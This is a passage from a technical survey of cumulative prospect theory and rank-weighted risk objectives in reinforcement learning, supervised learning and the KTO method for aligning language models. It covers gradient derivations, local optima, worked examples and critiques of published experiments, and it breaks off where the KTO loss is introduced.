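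An electricity experiment shows more clearly how the objective affects outcomes, because it compares the policies' returns instead of a score designed for one of them. The policy controls how much electricity a house with solar panels and a battery buys or sells over 24 hours. Lepel and Barakat trained policies with three weighting functions and examined 10,000 test runs of each. The risk-averse policy kept energy in the battery until late in the day, and its bad outcomes were the mildest. The risk-seeking policy sold heavily when prices were high, at the risk of having to buy electricity back later, and its good outcomes were the best. The policy trained without distortion had the highest average return.

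### Gradients for distortion risk measures

Nithia Vijayan and L. A. Prashanth had already derived the gradient of a distortion risk measure in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*. Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2025), in *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, restate it as

−∫ g′(1 − F(x)) ∇F(x) dx,

where g is the distortion function, F(x) is the chance of a return of at most x, and ∇F(x) is the gradient of that chance. The algorithm estimates F(x) by the fraction of runs with a return of at most x. It estimates ∇F(x) by the average log-gradient, with runs above x counting as zero.

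This approach also amounts to giving each run a multiplier, but one measured down from the highest possible return, M, instead of up from the reference point. For the returns 0, 1, 2 and 5 with g(p) = 2p − p² and M = 5, the multipliers are −6, −5.5, −4.5 and 0, each 6 less than the corresponding multiplier from the CPT theorem. Subtracting the same constant from every multiplier does not change the true gradient, because the log-gradients of all runs average zero. In a finite batch, their average is rarely exactly zero, so the two estimates differ in their noise.

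Lepel and Barakat's theorem extends Vijayan and Prashanth's by adding a reference point, value functions and the freedom to choose w⁺ and w⁻ separately. The two theorems give the same gradient when felt value equals the amount of money and a single function determines the weights of both gains and losses.

### Weighting runs by their rank

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed for deep networks. Its objective simplifies CPT by using a single weighting function for the whole distribution of returns, from worst to best. The algorithm sorts a batch of complete runs by return and multiplies each run's contribution by a weight that depends only on its rank. The rest of the algorithm resembles PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

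The derivation of the simple rank weights contains a faulty step. The full gradient formula contains products of one run's utility and another run's log-gradient. Markowitz and colleagues drop these products, arguing that they average zero because the two runs are independent. This is true of two runs picked at random, but the formula pairs a run only with runs that rank below it, or only with those that rank above it, and the log-gradients of low-ranking runs do not average zero. Their average determines the gradient of the chance of a low return, which the formula needs.

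The shortened formula can give a slope with the wrong sign. Suppose a policy earns 101 with probability p and 100 otherwise, and the objective gives the better return a weight of p². The value is 100 + p², so its slope at p = 0.5 is 1. The rank weights average 0.5 for the better half of the runs and 1.5 for the worse half. The shortened formula gives a slope of 0.5 × 101 − 1.5 × 100 = −99.5, so training would make the worse return more likely.

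In practice, the algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, before applying the weights. With a baseline of 100.5, the estimated slope in the example is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. For a weight of p³, the estimate is also 1, but the true slope is 0.75. Markowitz and colleagues present the baseline as a way to reduce noise without changing the average estimate, but here the method fails without it. With the baseline, the method sensibly learns more from runs of certain ranks, but it does not follow the gradient of the stated objective.

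The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. There were two robots and three tasks, and every combination had five training runs with different random seeds. The experiments compared four objectives: the plain average, a version of CPT with Tversky and Kahneman's functions, a pessimistic distortion and an optimistic distortion. Under the pessimistic distortion, a run at the 5th percentile counts about five times as much as one at the 95th.

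The pessimistic objective produced higher total reward and fewer costly events than the other three, including CPT. With the same setting, it also beat PPO and a related method, TRPO, on both measures in five of the six environments, and a milder setting did so in the sixth. When the designers fixed the permitted cost in advance, the pessimistic systems earned more reward at that cost than all the competing methods. Sorting and the need for complete runs made training modestly longer than PPO's, by 13% without a cost limit and 16% with one.

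Markowitz and colleagues attribute the result to how the policy learns. Attention to bad runs keeps the policy's actions varied for longer, so it explores more. This attention also directs each update to the situations the policy handles worst. They note that exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because one competing method varied its actions even more but earned less reward. The experiment is discouraging for someone who wants a CPT-trained system, because human-like weighting was not the best way to get a safe robot and the benefit came from a distortion that people do not show.

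### Using second derivatives

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the value still rises in some directions. An algorithm that uses only the gradient can slow down or stop there. Pachal and colleagues therefore also estimate the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each update uses the gradient and the Hessian to approximate the objective locally, then maximises that approximation minus a penalty proportional to the cube of the distance moved.

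Their method finds a point where the gradient is nearly zero and no direction curves upwards by more than a small amount. It needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5 updates of 1/ε² runs each, or 1/ε^3.5 runs in total. (Lepel and Barakat quote the total as 1/ε³.) Halving ε takes about 11 times as many runs, compared with 16 for CPT-PG. However, the distortion function must have three bounded derivatives, and a full Hessian for 1,000 parameters has a million entries. The method covers only distortion functions, so using it for CPT would require a new derivation with a reference point and value functions.

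In one test, cliff walking, a system crosses a grid next to a cliff and loses heavily if it falls. The distorted objective was the Gini deviation, with g(p) = p − p². All the systems trained with an extra penalty for distance from the goal, but the scores below exclude it.

| Method | Average return | Standard deviation | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, plain average | −16.2 | 0.5 | −22 | −16 |
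| Newton, plain average | −16.0 | 0.9 | −24 | −16 |
| Gradient only, Gini deviation | −14.1 | 5.4 | −123 | −12 |
| Newton, Gini deviation | −13.6 | 4.9 | −123 | −12 |

The systems with the distorted objective took the short path along the cliff and occasionally fell. Most of the difference comes from the objective, since using the Hessian improved the average return by only 0.2 or 0.5. The systems trained on the plain average ended with a lower average return than the others, which suggests they had stopped at a policy that did not maximize it.

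The Gini deviation itself is unlikely to explain the higher average, because it measures only spread. A sure return has a Gini deviation of zero however large it is, so truly maximising the deviation would not favour high returns. But the experiments used the shortened gradient formula from Markowitz and colleagues, so the systems did not follow its true gradient.

The same doubt applies to a second test, in which a simulated humanoid robot earned 103.0 on average with no distortion, 114.4 with g(p) = 2p − p² and 124.8 with the Gini deviation. Pachal and colleagues suggest that extra weight on the best runs speeds up learning. Markowitz and colleagues found that extra weight on the worst runs helped in Safety Gym, and warned that an optimistic system neglects everything it does badly. The two studies used different tasks and training methods, so both observations may be correct, but neither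 gives a general reason to expect CPT's inverse-S weighting to improve learning.

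## Local optima and checks on a trained policy

The convergence theorems for CPT-SPSA and CPT-PG guarantee only that training approaches a stationary point, which may be a poor policy. Gradient ascent moves uphill from the starting policy, so if the CPT value has two peaks, the starting policy determines which one training reaches. The lower peak is a local optimum, which is better than every policy near it but not the best overall.

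### A dip between two options

Suppose a system chooses between a safe arm that pays 1 and a risky arm that pays 2.5 or nothing with even chances. Felt value equals the payoff, and the weighting function is Tversky and Kahneman's with γ = 0.61. A policy that takes the risky arm with probability p receives at least 1 with probability 1 − p/2, and 2.5 with probability p/2. Its CPT value is therefore

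w(1 − p/2) + 1.5 w(p/2).

| Probability of the risky arm | Average return | CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2% | 1.005 | 0.994 |
| 13% | 1.033 | 0.990 |
| 50% | 1.125 | 1.004 |
| 80% | 1.200 | 1.029 |
| 100% | 1.250 | 1.052 |

As p increases, the average return rises throughout, but the CPT value falls until p is about 0.13 and then rises. A policy that starts with p above this point learns to take the risky arm, which is the best policy, while one that starts below it learns to take the safe arm, with a CPT value about 5% below the best.

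The dip comes from the steep slope of the weighting function near certainty. Taking the risky arm 2% of the time lowers the chance of getting at least 1 from 100% to 99%, which subtracts 0.088 from the policy's value, while the new 1% chance of getting 2.5 adds only 0.083. The safe arm is a local optimum for every γ below 2/3. Smoothing the ends of the weighting function by 0.01 moves the dip to about 11% but does not remove it.

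### Where the extra peaks come from

In that example, the weighting function alone creates the second peak. The value function can also create one, without any probability weighting, if the policy sets an amount instead of choosing between fixed options. Suppose the delivery van's owner is $50 short of the day's goal, which is the reference point. The owner can bet up to $50 at even odds on either side of a coin that lands heads 52% of the time. With the standard value function, betting $50 on heads has a value of −62.1, betting $50 on tails −67.3, and not betting −70.4. The lowest value, −70.8, is at a bet of about $16 on tails. An optimiser that starts with more than that on tails will raise the bet to $50, although heads is the better side. This happens because the value function's curvature for losses makes a spread of losses preferable to a certain loss in between.

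The policy's parameterization is another source of non-concavity. A neural network usually produces a score θ for an action and converts it to a probability, for example 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). This curve is S-shaped, so even the average return is not a concave function of θ. In the two-armed problem, this only slows training on average return, because the average still rises with θ everywhere. But training can be very slow when the policy almost always picks the wrong arm, because the curve is nearly flat at its ends and the gradient there is close to zero.

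Earlier work showed that, for policies that store each action probability separately, every stationary point of the average return is an optimal policy. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* that this does not hold in general for nested risk measures such as CVaR. They also derived a limit on how far a stationary point can fall short of the optimum, and found problems in which the shortfall reaches that limit.

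In their simplest example, one arm costs 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and the other always costs 0.5. The second arm is better on average and by CVaR. But if the policy takes the first arm more than 12.5% of the time, at least a tenth of all outcomes cost 1, so the average of the worst tenth stays at 1. The gradient is zero, so a policy that starts with equal probabilities never improves.

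Lepel and Barakat suggest looking for conditions under which a stationary point of the CPT value is also an optimal policy. The two-armed problem with γ = 0.61 shows that the standard weighting function does not guarantee this in general.

### How hard is the exact problem?

The clearest hardness results are for the related problem of getting a high enough average return while keeping the variance below a limit. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

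The proof starts from the puzzle of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. It turns the list into a decision problem in which half of all runs end immediately with a return of zero. In the other half, the system passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if every run returns zero. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the choices +3, +5 and −8 achieve this. A fast method for telling whether a zero-variance policy exists would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

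The result holds for policies that use past rewards, whether or not they are randomized. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms for these policies that are practical when the rewards are small whole numbers. If the policy depends only on the current state and time, the problem stays hard even with such rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still noted the lack of an efficient approach.

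Prashanth and colleagues cite this result as a sign that risk-sensitive problems are generally hard, but it does not prove that maximising the CPT value is NP-hard. The proof depends on the requirement that the variance be zero. A system maximising the CPT value in the same decision problem would choose the gain every time.

For CPT itself, the search over outcome distributions by Brihaye and colleagues gives an upper limit on the difficulty, but they do not prove that a fast algorithm is impossible. Their algorithm divides the space of outcome probabilities into small cells and tests one point in each. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of different outcomes. If felt values go up to 1, the slope of the weighting function is at most 5.6 and the tolerated error is 0.01, their formula gives about 8 trillion cells for three outcomes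 and over 2 million trillion for four. They recommend a search that skips unpromising regions, but leave implementing the algorithm to future work. Their bound also requires the weighting function to have a limited slope, and the standard functions they list do not meet this requirement.

### Using the structure of a portfolio problem

Choosing investments is simpler because the policy is only a list of percentages, chosen once. In *Portfolio Optimization with Cumulative Prospect Theory Utility via Convex Optimization*, Luxenberg, Schiele and Boyd (2022) treat a set of past returns as equally likely outcomes and look for the portfolio with the highest CPT value. They don't address whether an investor should maximize CPT value.

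The CPT value is a difference of two parts built from convex and concave functions, and is not itself concave. The first method, minorization-maximization, uses this structure to construct a concave function that equals the CPT value at the current portfolio and never exceeds it elsewhere. A computer can reliably find the maximum of such a function, and moving there cannot lower the CPT value. The method repeats this until the portfolio stops changing. The convex-concave method, which is faster, fixes the decision weights at their current values, replaces the convex part of the value function with a straight line, solves the resulting problem and updates the weights. The third method is ordinary gradient ascent, which can handle far more data but only simple constraints.

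The structure requires that more extreme outcomes never get less weight. Inverse-S weighting violates this if most outcomes are gains, because it also overweights the smallest gains. Luxenberg and colleagues flatten those weights, which removes the steep slope near certainty that created the dip in the two-armed problem. Their results therefore provide little evidence about that kind of local optimum.

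The first test, with US stocks, bonds and Treasury bills, used parameters chosen to produce two peaks in CPT value. The best portfolio, with 14% in stocks and 30% in bonds, had a CPT value of 0.0334. A local optimum with 37% in stocks and 63% in bonds had 0.0332, so stopping there would lower the value by only 0.0002. Many other reasonable parameters reportedly give only one peak.

The main test used 14 asset classes and 600 monthly returns from 1972 to 2022. The mean-variance method in the table computes portfolios that trade off average return against variance, then picks the one with the highest CPT value.

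| Method | CPT value | Time from equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best mean-variance portfolio | 0.0395 | 0.6 seconds |
| Convex-concave | 0.0403 | 4.1 seconds |
| Minorization-maximization | 0.0403 | about 650 seconds |
| Gradient ascent | about 0.0403 | between the two above |

From 30 random starting portfolios, the two structured methods reached a score of 0.0403 every time. Gradient ascent had a median score of 0.0401 and a worst score of 0.0386, which was below the score of the simple mean-variance portfolio. Running gradient ascent from 10,000 starting points found nothing better than 0.0403. Local optima were therefore a minor problem here, but the test also gives little reason to use CPT, since the mean-variance portfolio came within 2% of the best score.

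Other methods also use convexity. *Decision Making under Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2022) splits the portfolio problem into easier subproblems, one of which can be solved exactly, though this can be slow with many scenarios. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* approximates the weighting function by a sum of power functions, then applies the convex-concave procedure to nested CPT. It finds only locally optimal policies, because methods that guarantee a global optimum can be slow.

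### Ways out of a poor optimum

Training from several starting points is the simplest remedy. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) recommends it for an algorithm that finds only local optima, and the spread of the gradient-ascent results above supports it. In the two-armed problem, if starting probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that three starts all fall below the dip is about 0.2%. But the starting policies must behave differently from each other. Randomly initialised networks often give all actions similar probabilities at first, so ten random seeds may all start near 50%.

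Another option is to begin with undistorted probabilities and introduce the distortion gradually. With γ = 1, the system in the two-armed problem learns to take the risky arm. It keeps doing so as γ falls to 0.61, which is the right choice at that value. If γ instead ends at 0.55, the risky arm is worth only 0.97 and the safe arm is better, but the system keeps taking the risky arm because it is still a local optimum. The portfolio tests offer some indirect support for gradual distortion, since starting from the best mean-variance portfolio made all three methods converge faster, but they don't show that such a start helps a system escape a poor optimum.

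Enforced exploration sets a minimum probability for every action early in training. In the two-armed problem, a minimum of 20% puts the policy above the dip, but a minimum of 5% does not, and the probability of taking the risky arm then falls to 5%. Unless the designer later removes the 20% minimum, the policy can never take the risky arm more than 80% of the time. Exploration can also do harm: in Huang and colleagues' example, a 20% minimum would keep the policy in the region where CVaR has no slope. Since each remedy fails in some simple problem, it makes sense to combine them and compare the results.

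### Checking the result

The checks should begin with the code, using small gambles with known answers. Any difference beyond rounding is a failure. Such errors are easy to miss, as Brihaye and colleagues' coupon example shows. By their own definition, the risky bet has a CPT value of 9.45, but they print 10.19. The printed figure comes from adding up the loss probabilities starting from zero instead of from the worst loss. For two coupons, the correct values are 21.79 for two safe bets (printed correctly), 21.89 for one of each (printed as 21.99) and 20.49 for two risky bets (printed as 21.18). The ranking is the same with either set of values. A test with only gains would have missed the error, so the test set should include gambles with several losses and a zero outcome.

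The two-armed problem can test the optimiser. Training that starts at 50% should end with the risky arm, and training that starts at 5% should end with the safe one. Any other result suggests a faulty gradient or a step that is too large.

The designer should then score the trained policy on fresh runs that weren't used to train it or to choose it over other candidates. Suppose ten candidates all have a true CPT value of 9.28, like the van's third route, and each is scored on 400 runs with a standard error of 1.7. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2.6 too high on average. A much lower score on fresh runs is the sign of this problem. The fresh runs should start where real runs will start and keep any randomness in the policy.

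Each score also needs a confidence interval. One method is the bootstrap, which draws many samples with replacement from the recorded returns, each as large as the original set, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of their CPT values. For 10,000 runs of the third route, this gives roughly ±0.7. The bootstrap cannot allow for disasters that never occurred in the runs. A more cautious method uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to put a band around the whole observed distribution, then calculates the CPT value at the band's best and worst edges. This gives about ±1.3 if the designer knows that returns always lie between $31 and $181. If the interval for the difference between two policies' scores includes zero, the designer cannot conclude from these runs that either policy is better.

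The designer should report the average return, CVaR and the worst returns alongside the CPT value. Suppose a system can pay $5 for a 1% chance of $400. With the standard parameters and a reference point of zero, this bet has a CPT value of about 1.9, so the system will take it, even though it loses $1 on average and the full $5 in 99% of cases. A policy whose CPT value rises while its average return falls may be doing what it was trained to do, but this is a failure if the people who bear the losses have not agreed to that trade. Even if no disaster occurs in 10,000 runs, the probability of one per run could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence).

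The designer can check whether training stopped at a poor optimum by training other policies on the average and on CVaR, then scoring every policy by all three criteria. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) provides a gradient method for the CVaR policy that does not require the transition probabilities. Each policy should do best by its own criterion. If the policy trained on the average has a higher CPT value than the one trained on CPT, the CPT training has failed. This check would detect the poor optimum in the two-armed problem, where the average-trained policy takes the risky arm and has a CPT value of 1.05, compared with 1.00 for the CPT-trained policy. If a comparison policy loses by its own criterion, its own training has failed, and outscoring it is not evidence that the CPT training worked. If all three policies behave alike, the CPT objective has made no practical difference.

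The last check is sensitivity to the parameters. Rescoring recorded runs with different parameters shows whether the ranking of the existing policies changes, without new simulations. Retraining with those parameters shows whether the behaviour changes too. The check fails if the preferred behaviour reverses within the range of published estimates. This happens in the two-armed problem, where the risky arm is better only when γ is above about 0.57. Even with γ = 0.61, using the standard exponent of 0.88 for felt value lowers the risky arm's value to 0.94 and makes the safe arm better. In such a case, the designer would do better to ask the people concerned about that particular choice than to rely on average parameters.

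## Minimising a CPT-weighted loss in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict labels from labelled examples. A loss function measures the error on each example, and standard training minimises the average loss. As with returns, the average can be good even when a few outcomes are very bad.

*On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar, 2019) replaces the average loss with a sum that uses CPT's probability weighting. In its example, one model has a 5% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing, while another always loses 5.01. The first has the lower average loss, 5. But Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for losses gives the 5% chance a weight of 0.111, so the first model scores 11.1 and the second, which still scores 5.01, is better by this measure.

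The method leaves out CPT's reference point and value function. Every outcome is a loss and counts at its actual size, so the objective is a distortion risk measure rather than a full CPT value.

### Weights from ranks

Sort the losses of the n training examples from smallest to largest, and write ℓ₍ᵢ₎ for the loss in position i. The objective is

(1/n) Σ w′(i/n) ℓ₍ᵢ₎,

where w′ is the slope of the weighting function. Liu and colleagues use a cubic that Rieger and Wang proposed to keep CPT values finite,

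w(p) = [(3 − 3b) / (a² − a + 1)] × [p³ − (a + 1)p² + ap] + p,

with a and b between 0 and 1. The curve crosses the diagonal at p = a, and b is its smallest slope, so no example gets a weight below b. If b = 1, all the weights are 1 and the objective is the average loss.

Liu and colleagues chose a = 0.5 for their experiments. The weights are then

w′(p) = 1 + 4(1 − b)(3p² − 3p + 0.5).

For b = 0.3, the main setting, they are as follows.

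| Position in the ranking of losses | Weight |
|---|---|
| Easiest or hardest example | 2.40 |
| 5th or 95th percentile | 2.00 |
| 25th or 75th percentile | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.30 |

The hardest 5% of examples together have 11% of the total weight, and so do the easiest 5%.

The formula assumes that no two losses are equal. If a program gives tied examples the same p, the share of losses no larger than theirs, then both models' largest losses in the opening comparison get the weight 2.4. The scores become 12.00 and 12.02, and the wrong model scores better. Giving tied examples consecutive ranks, in any order, avoids this error.

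### The training loop

Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the loss of every example with the current parameters.
2. Sort the losses and give the one in position i the weight w′(i/n).
3. Multiply the gradient of each example's loss by its weight, and average the products.
4. Move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

When training a neural network, Liu and colleagues rank the losses within each mini-batch, a small random group of examples. Ranking within a very small batch changes the weights noticeably. With five examples and b = 0.3, the easiest example gets a weight of 1.06 and the hardest 2.40, although the weighting function weights both ends equally. With 100 examples, the two weights are 2.32 and 2.40.

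Step 3 treats the weights as constants, even though they depend on the parameters through the ranks. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic that works if small changes in the parameters do not alter the weights drastically. In fact it gives the exact gradient almost everywhere:

1. If no two losses are equal, a small enough change in the parameters leaves their order unchanged, because the losses change continuously.
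2. As long as the order is unchanged, every weight is constant, so the objective is a fixed weighted sum of the losses.
3. The gradient of that sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, which is what the algorithm computes.

The objective can have a kink only where two losses are equal and about to swap ranks. In *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that the objective is differentiable almost everywhere if each loss changes at a limited rate. They add a little random noise to each training step so that it does not land exactly on a kink. They prove that the gradient shrinks on average as training proceeds, but that proof assumes an objective without kinks, and sorting the losses usually creates them.

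This gradient is simpler than the one for reinforcement learning, because the parameters change only the size of each loss and not its probability.

### Why extra weight on easy examples creates local optima

Many simple models have convex losses. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. The average of convex losses is also convex, and so is a rank-weighted sum if the weights never fall as the loss rises. The sum of the k largest losses, S_k, is the largest total loss over all groups of k examples. It is convex because the maximum of several convex functions is convex. The rank-weighted objective equals the smallest weight times the sum of all losses, plus each increase in weight times the matching S_k. These multipliers are nonnegative, so the objective is convex.

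If the weights are high at both ends of the ranking, they decrease over its easier half. Each decrease subtracts a multiple of some S_k, so the result may not be convex.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and four training examples. Two have losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², and the other two have fixed losses of 9 and 16. With b = 0.3, the weights from easiest to hardest are 0.825, 0.3, 0.825 and 2.4. When θ is positive and small, the part of the weighted sum that depends on θ is

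0.825(θ − 1)² + 0.3(θ + 1)².

The CPT-weighted loss is 1.125 at θ = 0 and falls to 0.88 at θ = 0.47. By symmetry there is a second minimum at θ = −0.47, with a peak between them. The average loss has a single minimum at θ = 0, where the first two examples both have a loss of 1. At θ = 0.47, their losses are 0.28 and 2.15. Because the easiest example gets a high weight, the weighted loss is lower when the model fits one of the two better and the other worse.

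### The experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial regression problem with five normally distributed features. The label was the sum of the features plus a little noise, except that the first feature counted double when it was above 1.645. The 5% of examples where this happens served as the minority. The models were trained on 2,000 examples and tested on 20,000. For every b below 1, the weighted objective produced a lower minority loss than least squares, which minimises the average loss. The two methods became more alike as b approached 1.

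This setting favours the method because the minority's examples are almost exactly the hardest 5%. Least squares gives the first feature a coefficient of about 1.22, although the best value is 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority. The average loss is about 1.34 for the minority and 0.025 for the majority. By a rough calculation, setting b = 0.3 raises the coefficient to 1.35. The minority's average loss falls to about 0.93, the majority's more than doubles to about 0.055, and the overall average rises.

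The second experiment used the COMPAS data, which record whether criminal defendants in the United States reoffended. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression models on 90% of the data and tested them on the rest. They split the defendants into two groups by each of seven yes-or-no attributes and reported the higher of the two groups' error rates. The model with b = 0.3 misclassified more people than the model with standard training. Its worst-group error rates varied less across attributes, but this does not mean that any of these groups had a lower error rate.

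In the third experiment, a neural network classified photographs of faces as male or female. The fairness measures compared white people with everyone else across ten training runs. Reweighing is an older method that weights examples so that group and label are statistically independent.

| Measure (ideal value) | Standard training | Reweighing | Human-aligned, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1) | 0.8767 | 0.8767 | 0.8751 |
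| Gap in positive predictions (0) | −0.0881 | −0.0875 | −0.0825 |
| Gap in false negative rates (0) | 0.0502 | 0.0518 | 0.0440 |
| Theil index of inequality (0) | 0.0855 | 0.0824 | 0.0859 |

The gap in positive predictions was 0.0056 smaller than with standard training. The standard deviations between runs were about 0.02, so the standard error of this difference is almost 0.01. None of the method's fairness gains over standard training exceeds one standard error, so this experiment provides hardly any evidence that the weighting makes a model fairer.

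### Who gains from the weighting?

In *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (2019), Liu and colleagues expected their method to avoid drastic losses for every group. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, whose comments were published with the paper, accepted that the objective discourages drastic losses but asked why these should be the losses of minorities.

The weights depend only on the losses, so a group gains weight only if its examples are near either end of the ranking. With b = 0.3, a group that makes up 5% of the data and has losses between the 60th and 65th percentiles gets only 2.2% of the weight. The examples with the highest losses may also be mislabelled. *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* (Lee, Park and Shin, 2020) describes methods that train on low-loss examples for this reason, and classifies them as risk-seeking.

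Putting extra weight on the best outcomes can cause unfairness. Suppose one model has a loss of 10 for everybody, and another has a loss of 0.5 for a favoured 5% and 10.5 for everyone else. Both average 10, but with b = 0.3 the second has a weighted loss of 9.4, so it ranks above the first. It would still rank higher if everyone else's loss were 11.1, even though its average would then be worse. The symmetrical weighting function gives the harder half of the examples half of the total weight, the same as the plain average.

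A later experiment also suggests that the human-aligned objective does not measure fairness in general. In *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2023) compared four algorithms for minimising the objective. Their own algorithm reached the lowest value, 0.496, compared with 0.538 to 0.609 for the others. It had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap in positive predictions, but also the largest gap in false negative rates, 0.052. The algorithm that minimised the objective least well had the smallest such gap, 0.016.

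The reviewers had a more basic doubt about the word "human". CPT describes how people judge money, while the losses in machine learning are often stand-ins chosen because they are easy to minimise. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the paper borderline and asked for a justification for applying CPT to such losses. One could test this by asking people to choose between models with different patterns of error, but Liu and colleagues did not test any human choices.

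### CVaR as an alternative

One reviewer suggested that a risk-averse objective such as CVaR might have the same effect. CVaR counts only the worst fraction α of examples, so its weights never fall as the loss rises. It therefore stays convex for convex losses and gives no extra weight to the few examples with the lowest losses. In the artificial regression, CVaR with a small α gave the minority a lower loss than the human-aligned objective did, but gave the majority a higher one. The minority's loss rose sharply as α approached 1, where CVaR becomes the average loss.

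Ignoring most examples can make a classifier uninformative. When Liu, Huang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the worst 5% of losses in a small two-class problem, the model assigned a probability of about 0.5 to nearly every example, which avoided large losses but barely distinguished the classes. Small batches also make training harder, since the worst 5% of a batch of 100 is only five examples. In image-classification tests by Lee and colleagues, penalising the variance of the losses within each batch worked better than minimising their CVaR.

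The human-aligned weights have the advantage of giving every example a weight of at least b. But a mixture of the average loss and CVaR can also do this, while remaining convex and putting no extra weight on the easiest examples.

### From training data to new data

A model with a low weighted loss on its training examples may do worse on new ones. Uniform convergence bounds limit how large this gap can be for all the candidate models at once. Rank weights complicate the proof because each example's weight depends on all the other examples.

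In *Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning*, Khim, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed that the gap shrinks like 1/√n, as it does for the average loss, if the weights change at a limited rate along the ranking, as the cubic's do. For weights that jump, such as CVaR's, they proved only a slower rate of n^(−1/4), but in their simulations the gap shrank at similar rates for all the objectives. Neither result covers Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, because its weights grow without limit at both ends.

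Liu, Huang and colleagues instead bound the error in the whole distribution of losses, for all the models at once. The error in the objective is then at most that bound times the weighting function's steepest slope and the largest possible loss, D, as with the sample estimate of a CPT value. For CVaR, the resulting bound also shrinks at the rate 1/√n, but it is multiplied by a slope of 1/α.

Suppose a designer has 10,000 examples and 1,000 candidate models. With 95% confidence, the observed share of losses below any level is within 0.053 of the true share for every model. The error in the estimated average loss is then at most 5.3% of D. For the human-aligned objective with b = 0.3, the error is at most 12.7% of D. For CVaR with α = 0.05, the bound is 106% of D, which is too loose to guarantee anything.

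The same bound covers many objectives at once, so a designer can use one test set to compare models by several criteria. Liu, Huang and colleagues did this for five image classifiers with accuracies of about 69%. Their CVaR figures need caution because, for every model, the figure given for the worst 5% of losses equals the average loss divided by 0.95. The average of the worst 95% of losses would have this value if the remaining 5% were close to zero.

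Newer theory on minimising these objectives is strongest for weights that never fall as the loss rises. In *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, Le (2026) proves that the sorted-loss gradient is still a valid generalised gradient when losses tie. Le also proves that the stationary points of the training objective approach those of the true objective as the sample grows. Both results require smooth models and weights of this kind, so they do not cover the human-aligned cubic.

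Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption about the weights in *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization*. Their solver for linear models reached solutions of similar accuracy faster than an existing method. *OrderDP* (2026) applies the theory to data pruning, which saves computation by training on only some of the examples. It analyses the resulting objective as a rank-weighted loss.

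For weights that are high at both ends, the 2023 method of Xiao, Ge and colleagues provably converges, though only to an approximate stationary point. They also give a version that restores the reference point and uses Tversky and Kahneman's weighting functions. In that version, an example's weight can jump when its prediction crosses the reference point, so its convergence proof has to assume that each step of the algorithm improves the objective.

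## Prospect theory in the training of language models

Human-aligned risk minimisation keeps CPT's probability weighting and drops its value function. The best-known use of prospect theory with language models is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). By contrast, it trains a model with a reference point and an S-shaped value function but does not distort probabilities.

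A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. After learning from a large body of text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies. Alignment then uses feedback to make good replies more probable and bad ones less so.

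The human feedback used to train language models is typically a choice between two replies to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to these choices and trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the choices themselves, without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each reply, which is cheaper to collect than a comparison.

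### The KTO loss

KTO compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before alignment. The outcome of a reply is

r = ln(its probability under the trained model / its probability under the reference model).

The quantity r is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. If every token of a 200-token reply has become about 6% more probable, r is about 12.

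The reference point z₀ is the average r of the replies that the model being trained would write. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model. Because sampling new replies is slow, KTO estimates z₀ from the current batch. It pairs each prompt with the reply to the next prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

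The losses are

λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a good reply,

λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a bad reply,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function. It replaces the usual power function, which made training numerically unstable. The constant β controls how quickly felt value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights of good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) replies. Training minimises the average loss over the labelled replies. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and both weights at their default of 1, the losses are as follows.

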